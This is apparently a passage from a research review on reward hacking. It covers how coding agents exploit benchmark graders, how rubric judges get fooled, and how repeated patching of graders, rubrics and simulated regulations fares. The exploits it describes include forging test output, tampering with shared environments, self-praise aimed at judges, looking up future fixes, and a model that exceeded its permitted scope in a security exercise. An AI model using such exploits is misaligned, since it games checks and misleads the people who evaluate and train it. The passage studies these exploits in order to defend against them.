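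During training, a model can learn to rely mainly on a small gap in the test system's isolation. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes bug-fixing tasks that came with the software project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug. The model looked ahead in that history in about 5% of attempts at training step 10 and in 99% by step 200. The remedy is to delete the later history, but an earlier run went 240 steps without this safeguard before a check revealed that it was missing.

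### Ten benchmarks and 219 flaws

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues introduced BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first works out how the benchmark calculates scores and where the output of a model under evaluation enters the grader. It then looks for eight classes of flaw and writes an exploit meant to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to the model under evaluation.

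Three of the eight classes concern poor isolation of the agent, which may share an environment with the grader, have access to the reference answers, or hold permissions that the task doesn't require. Two concern misplaced trust, where the grader runs the agent's text as code or accepts results that the agent could have altered. The other three are scoring faults. A language model judge may follow instructions hidden in an answer, text matching may be too loose, and the grader may skip a check or pass an attempt by default.

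BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits scored close to 100% on nine of them without solving any tasks. The tenth, AgentBench, mixes several kinds of task, and the exploit worked on only some of them.

Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws fixed is therefore a poor measure of progress, since a designer could fix a hundred single-task flaws and leave one that affects every task.

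These results show what an attacker can do, and ordinary models may behave differently. BenchJack reads the grader's source code, which a model under evaluation usually can't see, and Wang and colleagues did not test how often models use such exploits unprompted. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a judge reviewed 500 passing attempts by one model on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. It classed 24 attempts (4.8%) as reward hacking, and all 24 came from just 10 tasks.

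### One round of patches, then a fresh attack

Wang and colleagues gave each exploit and the list of flaws to a second coding agent, which patched the benchmark. The original exploits then almost always failed, so BenchJack's fresh attack on each patched version was the informative test.

| Benchmark | Agent's task | Still hackable after one round | Main remaining flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | Difficult software projects | 17 of 17 (100%) | Agent and grader share an environment |
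| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 74 of 75 (99%) | Answers recoverable from public data |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 228 of 241 (95%) | Shared environment |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 79 of 88 (90%) | Shared environment |
| SWE-bench Verified | Bug fixing | 400 of 500 (80%) | Submission can forge test output |
| NetArena | Network management | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | Agent's code runs inside the grader |
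| SWE-bench Pro | Software engineering | 171 of 731 (23%) | Submission can forge test output |
| AgentBench | Mixed | 135 of 903 (15%) | Some checks run in the agent's environment |
| OSWorld | Desktop computing | 29 of 369 (8%) | Weak rule for impossible tasks |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 52 of 812 (6%) | Loose text matching |

Only the four patches at the bottom of the table more than halved the hackable share. Several of the others were symptom patches. In SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the new exploit used larger files. In SWE-bench Verified, the patch rejected submissions containing certain kinds of file, so the new exploit moved its code to a kind that the patch still allowed.

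Even a benchmark that improved could contain a patch that addressed only a symptom. Some OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the agent is supposed to say so. The original grader let an agent pass these tasks by giving up immediately. The patch required at least three other actions first, but an agent could then pass by waiting three times before giving up, because the grader still didn't require a reason why the task was impossible.

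Patches that removed a dangerous feature did better. The graders in AgentBench, OSWorld and WebArena originally ran text from the agent as code. The patched graders read it as plain data or allowed only a short list of operations, and no obvious variant of the original attacks would work.

Wang and colleagues then ran three rounds of patching and renewed attack on the four benchmarks that had responded best. The hackable share fell in every round and ended below 10% on all four, reaching zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

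### Why a shared environment defeats patches

According to Wang and colleagues, the best predictor of whether a patch holds is whether the grader reads data produced outside the agent's control. Terminal-Bench's patch, for example, put secret random markers around the test output so that the agent couldn't pass off its own text as a result. But the agent fully controlled the machine on which the tests later ran, so it could replace software the tests relied on and make forged results appear between the genuine markers.

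If another check were added on the same machine, the agent could tamper with that too. Running the tests in a separate environment, and copying in only the agent's work, fixes the cause. This requires changing the benchmark's design, not just the grader's code. Wang and colleagues also recommend using deterministic scoring, which leaves no judge for the agent to persuade, and reporting results in a fixed format, which is harder to forge than lines of printed text.

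SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified can be roughly compared because both require agents to change real software. The patched version of SWE-bench Pro cut off the network, kept test results apart from the agent's files and interpreted them outside the test environment. It was still 23% hackable, compared with 80% for SWE-bench Verified. However, the new exploits for SWE-bench Pro succeeded on 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%) and on none of the 465 tasks in other languages. Some of the apparent security may therefore exist only because the attacker had no working exploit for those languages.

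MLE-bench shows that isolating the grader isn't enough to keep the answers from an agent. After the patch, the agent could no longer access the private copy of the answers, but it could still recover them online because the benchmark's tasks were built from public data.

Wang and colleagues also identified their predictor after seeing the results, and some benchmarks are hard to classify. They cite some parts of OSWorld and AgentBench as examples of successful separation and other parts as examples of failed separation. The rule makes good engineering sense, but sorting ten benchmarks after the fact is a weak test of it.

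### What "unhackable" leaves open

The three-round result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks in general because the four benchmarks tested had already responded well to patching. OSWorld and WebArena were below 10% after a single round. The coding agent Claude Code carried out both the attacks and the repairs, so a flaw it tends to overlook could survive every round, and "unhackable" means only that Claude Code failed to hack the benchmark.

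A low hack rate can also hide a useless grader, since no exploit succeeds against one that rejects every submission.

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. One model, the hacker, looks for an exploit and another, the fixer, patches the grader. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the patch only if the solver passes. The loop ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds. Zhong and colleagues then test the patched grader with stronger models from outside the loop. They also give one of these models descriptions of published exploits.

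On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, patching lowered the success rate of the published exploits only from 50% to 39%. The success rate of attacks that the stronger model devised itself fell from 39% to 17%. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%, partly because some patches required one particular way of solving a task. These results support Wang and colleagues' view that patching alone can't secure this benchmark.

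Some Terminal-Bench tasks can't be graded reliably in their current environment. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the test environment, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no change to the grader's code could distinguish the two.

### Repeated fixes to a grader for GPU code

KernelBench tests models on writing fast GPU programs, called kernels. Its grader compares each kernel's output with that of a reference program and measures how much faster the kernel runs. Teams that used KernelBench for reinforcement learning soon had to patch it.

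*Kevin* (2025) describes a fault in which a kernel could take the reference program's answer from memory, because the reference had run just before it. The team fixed this by running the kernel first. However, Zhong and colleagues list a known exploit in which a kernel that runs first alters the input data for both programs so that their outputs agree. A grader therefore has to protect the inputs as well as change the order. *CUDA-L1* (2025) reports that kernels did their work in parallel streams that the timer didn't track. The proposed fix makes the timer wait for every stream to finish.

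These separate reports on modified graders don't show how one reward changed over time. Zhong and colleagues tracked a single grader by running their loop on 100 KernelBench tasks that share it. Fixers working on different tasks could share patches, and the hacker could read the grader's code. The researchers saved the grader at several stages and tested each version on one task with the model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

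| Stage | Published exploits that worked | The model's own attacks that worked | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before patching | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Iteration 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| Iteration 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Iteration 13 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The table shows the graders after Zhong and colleagues corrected patches that were too strict. Without the correction, the grader at iteration 5 stopped nearly all the attacks but also rejected every honest solution. Once they relaxed the checks, many attacks worked again. From iteration 8 onward, the same correction let honest solutions pass again without letting any of the tested attacks through.

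The strict patches had stayed in place because the solver on KernelBench was a fixed reference solution instead of a model. This solution didn't use the standard method for loading GPU code, so it kept passing after the patches blocked that method. A fixer noticed and repaired the problem at iteration 11. The next exchange of patches between tasks brought it back, and the uncorrected final grader accepted no honest solutions. A patch can evidently overfit to the test that checks whether honest solutions still pass, as well as to the exploit.

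The zeros in the table come from a fixed collection of attacks. The attacking models wrote their kernels once, without seeing the grader, and the researchers scored the same kernels against every version of the grader. This is a demanding form of replay because the fixer had never seen these attacks. The patches converged against them, but not against the hacker inside the loop, which could read the grader's code and was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations.

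A failed search for exploits can be misleading. In a weaker version of the loop, the hacker couldn't read the grader and fixers didn't share patches. The hacker gave up after two iterations, so the loop marked the task as robust. Yet 52% of the published exploits still worked, and attacks by another model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before any patching.

The successful KernelBench repairs included a design change that put the reference program and the submitted kernel in separate processes. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further by running each kernel inside complete AI software and measuring its speed and accuracy from processes that the kernel can't reach. Newer graders still face older exploits. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks and a language model rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) as exploits. Of these, 100 hid work from the timer in the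 way that *CUDA-L1* had described eight months earlier. The count excludes any such attempts that went undetected.

### Patching while a model trains

Benchmark designers can make repairs between evaluations, but in a large training run the model keeps searching for exploits while the team repairs the graders. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by the AI company Reflection, describes how the company's team handled this for software tasks. The team graded each submission in a separate environment and removed later changes and other traces of the solution from the repositories. A judge model then examined every submission that passed. If it found reward hacking, the attempt earned no more than a failed one of the same length.

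The team updated the judge's instructions during training as the model discovered new hacks. In their synthetic command-line tasks, the agent and the grader at first shared an environment, but this proved too easy to hack, so the team separated them. The team also had another agent, given a catalogue of known hacks, try to earn full reward with wrong or incomplete solutions, and discarded every task on which it succeeded.

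The team also removed tasks when new hacks turned up in training. The report says that the pool shrank but "converged" on the highest quality possible. Converging by deleting tasks is practical for a company that can choose nearly a million tasks from several million candidates, but a designer with only one task has to repair its reward.

Beam's judge was given only the finished code, and a correct fix copied from the internet can look just like an original one, so the environment has to prevent copying. Agents can easily switch to this exploit when another source of answers is removed. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), the developers removed later changes from the repositories, which closed off one source of the answer, but an audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had still downloaded the project or its fix from the code-hosting site GitHub.

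*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) comes closest to a full test of convergence during training. Before training, a dedicated hacking agent attacked the coding environments and the developers fixed the weaknesses it found. New weaknesses kept appearing over several rounds, and the developers repeated the process until the agent could no longer find an exploit in any environment. They still expected the model being trained to find new exploits as it improved, so they audited its attempts throughout training and gave confirmed hacks no reward.

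Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the run. That rate is low, but with about 25,000 attempts per training step, it still allows for a few hundred hacks per step. It also reflects several countermeasures, including earlier training on corrected examples of hacking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the patches.

Reflection also had an outside company, Gray Swan, test whether Beam would break stated limits to complete a task. When Beam could solve a security exercise within the permitted scope, it stayed there in all five attempts. When the only solution lay outside that scope, it went outside in four of five attempts. The rates are imprecise with so few attempts, but the safeguards in Beam's training had evidently not taught it to stop when there was no permitted solution.

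## Revising the rubrics that grade open-ended answers

A grader can test code by running it, but can't do the same with medical advice or research summaries, so developers who train models on such tasks often score answers against rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A training set needs thousands of rubrics, and repairing one fixes the reward for only one question.

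### Judge error and rubric gaps

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The model's answer states that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, recommends asking a pharmacist, and suggests taking 10 grams of paracetamol a day instead. Two judges apply the same invented rubric:

| Criterion | Points available | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
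| Explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and harm the kidneys | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist or doctor | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The answer never mentions kidneys, so the lenient judge's extra five points are a judge error. The suggested dose is more than twice the usual daily maximum, but neither judge deducts points for it because no criterion covers the dose. This is a gap in the rubric, which a better judge would not fix. *CARE* (2026) also distinguishes between two rubric repairs, rewriting a criterion that has a loophole and adding a new criterion where coverage is missing.

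Mahmoud and colleagues measured judge error separately from gaps in the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three frontier models then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any difference in score came from the judging.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the training judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

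The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. They marked a multi-part criterion as met when the answer met only some of its parts, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact point.

A judge's bias can also stay hidden for hundreds of training steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge, such as a bonus for self-praise or particular words. Six of their eight training runs led to reward hacking, which began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin sooner when the favoured habit already appeared more often in good answers. A 100-step check would have missed the bias in six of the eight runs.

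### Why a good judge can still prefer worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. The three panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

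The likely explanation is that people and models can easily list what a good answer should mention, but can't list everything that might be wrong with it. In these rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that check whether the content is correct or penalise unwanted content. Training raised the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

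Multiplying those changes by the weights gives a rough estimate of the incentive. The gain on presence criteria adds about 13.4 points out of 100, and the loss on the other criteria subtracts about 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed all the other criteria, it would have lost only 4.4 points. An answer that covers more topics therefore earns more reward even if some of the added material is false. The trained model's answers became much longer and contained more incorrect claims.

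This evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with a different balance of criteria. They also ran each configuration only once, and all the judges were language models. The strong judge still helped, as overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine, compared with 2.26 under the weak judge, and by 0.31 in science, compared with 1.65.

### Adding criteria during training

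The most direct patch is to find an exploit in the model's answers and add a criterion that penalizes it. Huang and colleagues did this by hand in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), after they inspected training runs and found that models had learned to praise their own answers. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, where an answer includes the sentence "The following advice is the most relevant". Such a sentence can lead a judge to rate the advice as relevant. A rule against self-praise is a symptom patch, because the judge still treats an answer's description of itself as evidence, and a heading that repeats a criterion's wording might mislead it just as well.

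Rezaei and colleagues automated the search for new criteria. At each training step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers to a question, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. The language model then turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into about eight extra criteria.

They tested this on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from human-written rubrics. The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to a reference model's on two public benchmarks.

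| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Plus a fixed general list | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Plus criteria drawn from comparisons with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing answers worked best, but length explains much of the 8.6-point gain on AlpacaEval. Adjusting for length reduces the gain to 2.4 points, about the same as for the fixed list. The lead on Arena-Hard is more convincing, though that figure is not adjusted for length.

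Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error in the direction of each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding criteria lowers this limit only if they belong in the true objective. One of their examples shows how a wrong criterion could be added to a rubric. For a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. They treat the further statement that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide as a merit missing from the rubric. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that statement would reward an error.

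The method finds only differences between two answers, so it misses a bad habit that both share. Shared habits are more likely when the comparison is with the model from the previous step, since a model changes little between steps. The published algorithm also starts a new list of extra criteria at every step, so if a habit disappears from both answers, the criterion against it can disappear too, and the habit can return. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn more generally that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops. Rezaei and colleagues measured the quality of the trained models but did not try to exploit the revised rubrics, so their results don't show whether repeated revision converges.

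### Leaving criteria out at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric's text fixed and changes which criteria count. At each training step, the system ignores a random 30% or 50% of a rubric's criteria, and it ignores the same ones for every answer to a given question.

Suppose one answer beats its rivals by meeting a single four-point criterion that they miss, and another does so by meeting four one-point criteria. If the system drops each criterion half the time, both answers lead by two points on average. But the first answer's lead is always either four or zero, while the second's is between one and three about 88% of the time. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement does. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

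GPT-4o-mini judged answers during training, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, regraded answers to separate test questions. On science questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary method peaked near step 200, then fell 21.5 points to about 46% by step 600. With dropout, which here left out half the criteria at each step, the score fell 16.4 points and ended near 53%. On medical questions, the average score over steps 400 to 600 was 30.1% with dropout and 28.2% without. These figures come from one run per condition, but at least one dropout setting beat the ordinary method for all three model sizes in both subjects.

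Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. It hardly changes the best score reached during training, so a team that could recognise the peak and stop there would gain little from it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to find the peak without a stronger judge. They sample answers while the model can see the rubric, then compare the probabilities the model assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, the difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

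Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and the system independently drops each half the time, it drops all three together only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria as a group solves this, and it raised scores further. But no form of dropout can make up for a criterion that nobody wrote, because that criterion is missing at every step.

### Attacking a rubric before training

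In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) search for gaps in a rubric before training begins. An attacker model sees the rubric and writes an answer intended to meet every criterion while failing the task. A separate quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks whether the failure is real and serious. If it is, a repair model revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if the bad answer no longer gets full marks and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact. The next attack targets the revised rubric.

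On pairs of answers where one was known to be better, rubrics that a language model wrote directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing a flawed answer. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did better than those trained on rubrics from four other methods in 13 of 15 comparisons.

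Yang, Zhang and colleagues describe the process as converging because accuracy rises in the early rounds and then levels off. The plateau shows that further repairs stop helping on a fixed set of answer pairs. Because nobody wrote those pairs to exploit these rubrics, it doesn't show that new attacks fail.

The stopping rule doesn't show whether the process has converged either. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted revision. Three such rounds can occur because the attacks failed, or because they succeeded and the system rejected every repair. The loop also counts only attacks that earn full marks. During training, an exploit that meets four of five criteria still earns more than an honest answer that meets three, so a model can gain reward from exploits that the loop ignores.

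### Recursive Reward Improvement

*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* reports how often a new attack succeeded after a repair. The system uses no human-written training data, so a language model writes each clinical task and its rubric, which usually has only three to five criteria.

Before a task enters training, an attacker reads the rubric and writes an answer that earns as many points as possible while withholding any real medical knowledge. It might restate the request under tidy headings and recommend following current guidelines. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. A judge scores both, and the exploit's lead is

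Δ = s(exploit) − s(honest)

where s is the score under the rubric. The rubric passes if the honest answer wins by at least 0.20. Otherwise the model rewrites the task and the rubric, and the system tests the new version with a fresh exploit and a fresh honest answer. It adopts a rewrite only if Δ has fallen. After at most two rounds the task enters the training pool, even if the attacker still wins.

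Repair continues during training, now using answers from the model being trained. The system looks for cases where the answer with the highest rubric score loses to one that scored at least 0.15 lower when the two are compared without the rubric. A repair model then proposes new criteria. The system keeps a positive criterion only if the winning answer meets it and the losing answer does not, and a negative criterion only if the reverse is true. In the main run with a 9-billion-parameter model, the system accepted 1,451 criteria, 81% of them positive.

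This acceptance rule guarantees that each new criterion helps the better answer, but not that the better answer will outscore the exploit. One task asked for a teaching summary on collarbone injuries in adolescents. The exploit scored 1.00 on a rubric worth 19 points, and the better answer scored 0.47. The repair added a six-point criterion that required a specific consequence of the injury, where the old rubric had accepted a general remark. If nothing else changed, the exploit would now score 19/25, or 0.76, and the better answer about 15/25, or 0.60. The exploit's lead would shrink from 0.53 to 0.16.

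### What the second attack found

After the first patch during training, the new attack succeeded in 247 of 293 cases (84%). If the paper's definition of a win applies here, the honest answer may have been ahead by less than 0.20 in some of these cases.

The repairs before training covered 2,796 tasks. The exploit's average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01, so an answer with no medical content now scored about the same as an honest one. The honest answer led on 33% of these tasks, up from 0.1%, but only 22% reached the 0.20 margin. The other 78% entered training anyway, because removing them would have left a much smaller and less varied set of tasks.

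These figures probably overstate the fall in the lead. Answers and scores vary between attempts, and the system adopted a rewrite only when the measured lead had shrunk, so it adopted some rewrites by luck. Attacking each adopted rubric once more, with no selection afterwards, would give a fairer estimate.

The researchers also had a language model classify 12,147 exploits that arose during training on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In 33% of them, the answer contained wrong or unsafe material that no criterion penalised, the same kind of gap that Mahmoud and colleagues describe. Another 29% depended on loose wording, such as a criterion that an answer could meet just by mentioning a topic. In 14%, the rubric was wrong or outdated, or required one particular method when several were acceptable.

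A further 6% involved invented evidence. One rubric required named studies with sample sizes on a question that no trial had addressed. An answer with made-up studies scored 0.69, while one that correctly said there were no trials scored 0.14. Another 17% were false alarms, where the supposedly better answer was no better.

The loop cannot fix some of these faults. It can make a criterion stricter, but it has no independent way to check whether the criterion is true. On the scientific and business tasks, errors in the rubric's facts rose from 28% of exploits in the first half of training to 35% in the second. On the legal and financial tasks, false alarms rose from 19% to 30%. However, patches seldom created new exploits. Only 44 of 12,191 recorded cases relied on criteria left over from an earlier repair, and the researchers excluded these from the percentages above.

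### How much the repairs helped the trained models

The researchers tested the trained models on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 clinical tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The baseline models were trained on generated tasks and rubrics without any repair. The full system beat the baseline by 10.9 points with the 9-billion-parameter model and by 12.4 points with a 27-billion-parameter one.

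Most of that gain came from another part of the system, which rewrites the instructions for generating tasks and rubrics as training proceeds. With the smaller model, this step alone raised the score from 42.4 to 50.6, and the attacker and its repairs added the remaining 2.7 points. The ablation didn't include the larger model.

The test also uses rubrics, so it could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they judged answers without a rubric. But it deducts points for length, which should limit the reward for padding.

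### Why two rounds leave convergence untested

The 84% figure is the success rate of attacks after one patch. The paper reports that a second round patched the new exploits, but gives no comparable rate for attacks after that. If attacks kept succeeding 84% of the time, repairs would never end. If the rate halved with each patch after the first, it would drop below 3% after the sixth. The published result fits both patterns, and telling them apart would require patching the same rubrics repeatedly and reporting the rate after every round.

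The rate also depends on how the researchers check for exploits. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests generated rubrics on impossible tasks, each with a list of claims that an answer may and may not make. On 45 selected tasks, attacks succeeded at least 36% of the time against every rubric generator tested, but never against rubrics that followed the lists faithfully. When the researchers changed only the checker's configuration, keeping one generator's rubrics, the attack answers and the judge's scores fixed, the exploit rate was 33%, 67% or 76%. The 84% therefore can't be compared directly with rates from other studies, such as BenchJack's for coding benchmarks.

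In Recursive Reward Improvement, the judge was also stricter during tests than during training. When the system tested a rubric or a new criterion, it told the judge to credit only what the answer explicitly stated, an instruction the training judge didn't have. A rubric that passed could therefore still be exploitable in training through the judge errors Mahmoud and colleagues describe, such as crediting a claim the answer only implied.

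### Whether the lessons reached new rubrics

Repairing rubrics one at a time would matter less if the system learned to write better first drafts. A language model therefore keeps a memo of known exploits, which the system adds to the instructions for writing rubrics. After 17 versions, the memo banned verbs such as "mentions" and "discusses" and required specific claims that a judge could check, for example a test result and the action that should follow.

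The system scores each version of the memo by the attacker's average lead over the honest answer. It adds a penalty if honest answers score more than 0.02 above their initial level, because otherwise the memo could appear to improve by making rubrics easier. If a version does clearly worse than the best one so far, the system goes back to the earlier text.

These scores could show whether new rubrics became harder to exploit, but the appendices don't report how the scores changed from version to version. The indirect evidence is mixed. Loose wording, the memo's main target, accounted for 35% of exploits in the first half of the medical runs and 36% in the second. On legal and financial tasks, its share fell from 26% to 16%. But these are shares of the exploits found, so the drop could also mean that other kinds of exploit became more common. A direct test would use the first and last versions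 of the memo to write rubrics for the same new tasks, then run the same attacker on both sets before any repair.

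## A hundred rounds of patches to simulated regulations

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* studies patching over far more than two rounds. It introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in which a language model earns reward for doing as well as it can under the rules. Whenever the model exploits a loophole, a second model writes a rule against it, and training continues with that rule added. The main experiments ran for 10 rounds, and the researchers extended five of the rule systems to 100.

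Of the 72 environments, 32 come from real regulations with documented loopholes, such as the American rules on insider trading and airline tickets. The researchers removed institutions' later fixes and kept them as an answer key. A language model wrote another 20 environments around planted loopholes, and the last 20 are versions of those set in invented worlds.

### How a strategy earns reward

The model in training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sees the regulation, a scoring rubric and all the patches so far. In a social media environment, for example, the rubric gives 1 point per 1,000 views and subtracts 100 if the platform suspends the account. The model writes a plan in prose, without being told to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out which actions the plan involves, estimates their consequences from a hidden description of the environment, and adds up the points.

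The score then becomes a reward in two parts. A plan gets 0 if it violates any patch. Otherwise it gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank among the six plans in its group. If the best score so far is 500, a plan that scores 900 but violates a patch gets 0, while a compliant plan that scores 600 can get 2. If only one plan in the group complies, it gets at least 0.5 even if it scores 20, and training shifts the model towards it because the other five get 0.

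After each round, Gemini turns every successful exploit into a written constraint and adds it to the list. The rubric and the simulated environment never change. The patches therefore forbid particular ways of earning points without changing how many points each outcome is worth.

In the airline environment, the rubric gives a point for every dollar saved and 50 for reaching the destination. Suppose a ticket to city B costs $300 and a ticket to city C with a change at B costs $200. A traveller going to B who buys the second ticket and leaves the airport there scores 100 points more than one who buys the first. A constraint against deliberately skipping flights is a symptom patch, because those 100 points remain available to any plan that the checker doesn't recognise as skipping. A cause patch would remove the price difference.

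### Ten rounds against real loopholes

The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's weights unchanged. Each method could produce up to 60 plans per environment. Gemini 3 Flash, again the judge, then decided which historical fixes corresponded to a loophole the method had found.

| Method | Matched by first strategy found | Matched by all strategies |
|---|---|---|
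| Reinforcement learning with patches | 44.37% | 61.25% |
| One-pass sampling, no patches | 33.75% | 53.75% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 43.44% | 53.44% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 31.87% | 42.81% |

The unchanged model found fewer loopholes when given the growing list of patches than when given none. Reinforcement learning did better under the same patches, which supports the paper's claim that changing the weights helps the search keep finding new loopholes.

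Most of reinforcement learning's lead over one-pass sampling came from the first strategy it found. Later strategies added about 17 percentage points for reinforcement learning and 20 for one-pass sampling, so the totals are weak evidence that patches pushed the model towards additional loopholes. One plan can also match many amendments. For example, an airline plan that combined skipped flights, hand luggage only and a comparison of fuel surcharges matched nine of the ten real amendments.

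The advantage also depended on the environment. On the planted loopholes, evolutionary search slightly beat reinforcement learning in the realistic versions, and one-pass sampling beat reinforcement learning by 8.5 points in the invented worlds. The paper attributes this to how little is left to find in each of these environments after the planted loophole. Familiarity may also have helped with the historical cases, since news reports and forums discussed many of these loopholes before the model was trained.

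The matching is somewhat uncertain. The current version of the paper reports agreement of 0.86 between the judge and human annotators, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Another version reports 0.55. In that version's check, the two annotators rejected 12 of the 36 matches that the judge had accepted, counting only pairs on which they agreed with each other.

### Larger penalties

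Increasing the penalties for bad outcomes did little to stop the model from finding loopholes. In all 32 historical environments, the researchers multiplied the rubric's penalties by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. At the highest setting, the penalty for a suspended social media account was 2,000 points instead of 100. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of historical fixes that the model rediscovered stayed roughly the same.

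The airline plan suggests why. The airline could punish travellers by suspending their frequent-flyer accounts, so the plan advised them not to link those accounts to unusual bookings. A larger penalty makes that precaution more valuable but doesn't reduce the gain from the cheaper ticket. Similarly, no collision penalty could affect the boat that circled without hitting anything. The ranking step weakens penalties further, because a deduction changes a compliant plan's reward only if it changes the plan's rank or stops it from setting a new best score.

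This experiment counted a loophole as discovered however rarely the model used it, so larger penalties could have made some exploits less common without lowering the number discovered. Individual runs also seem noisy. In a related test on the insider-trading environment, the researchers tried five strengths of a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the share of fixes rediscovered varied between 30% and 60% with no clear trend. An average over 32 environments is more reliable than any one of those runs.

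### A hundred rounds

The five longer runs covered government purchasing, airline tickets, the salary cap in professional basketball, drug patents and credit cards.

| Environment | Loopholes found | Patches added | Step with the best score | Historical fixes matched | Pass rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government purchasing | 46 | 42 | 50 | 80% | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 54 | 0 | 70% | 17% |
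| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 12 | 36 | 30% | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 58 | 12 | 70% | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 32 | 1 | 80% | 0% |

Three of the five runs reached their best score by step 12, while the other two took until steps 36 and 50. The number of loopholes rose throughout the 100 rounds. Later strategies often scored lower and sounded more compliant but relied on the same mechanism as earlier ones. The paper singles out drug patents and credit cards as environments where the model adapted its plans to the wording of the patches but kept the underlying exploit.

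The loophole count is hard to interpret because a reworded exploit can count as a new one. In a separate analysis of 781 strategies from all three sets of environments, a language model reduced each strategy to its general mechanism and sorted them into 167 patterns. Only 23 of those patterns came from more than one area of regulation, so much of the repetition was within a single area. The 64 loopholes in the drug-patent run may likewise represent far fewer separate flaws.

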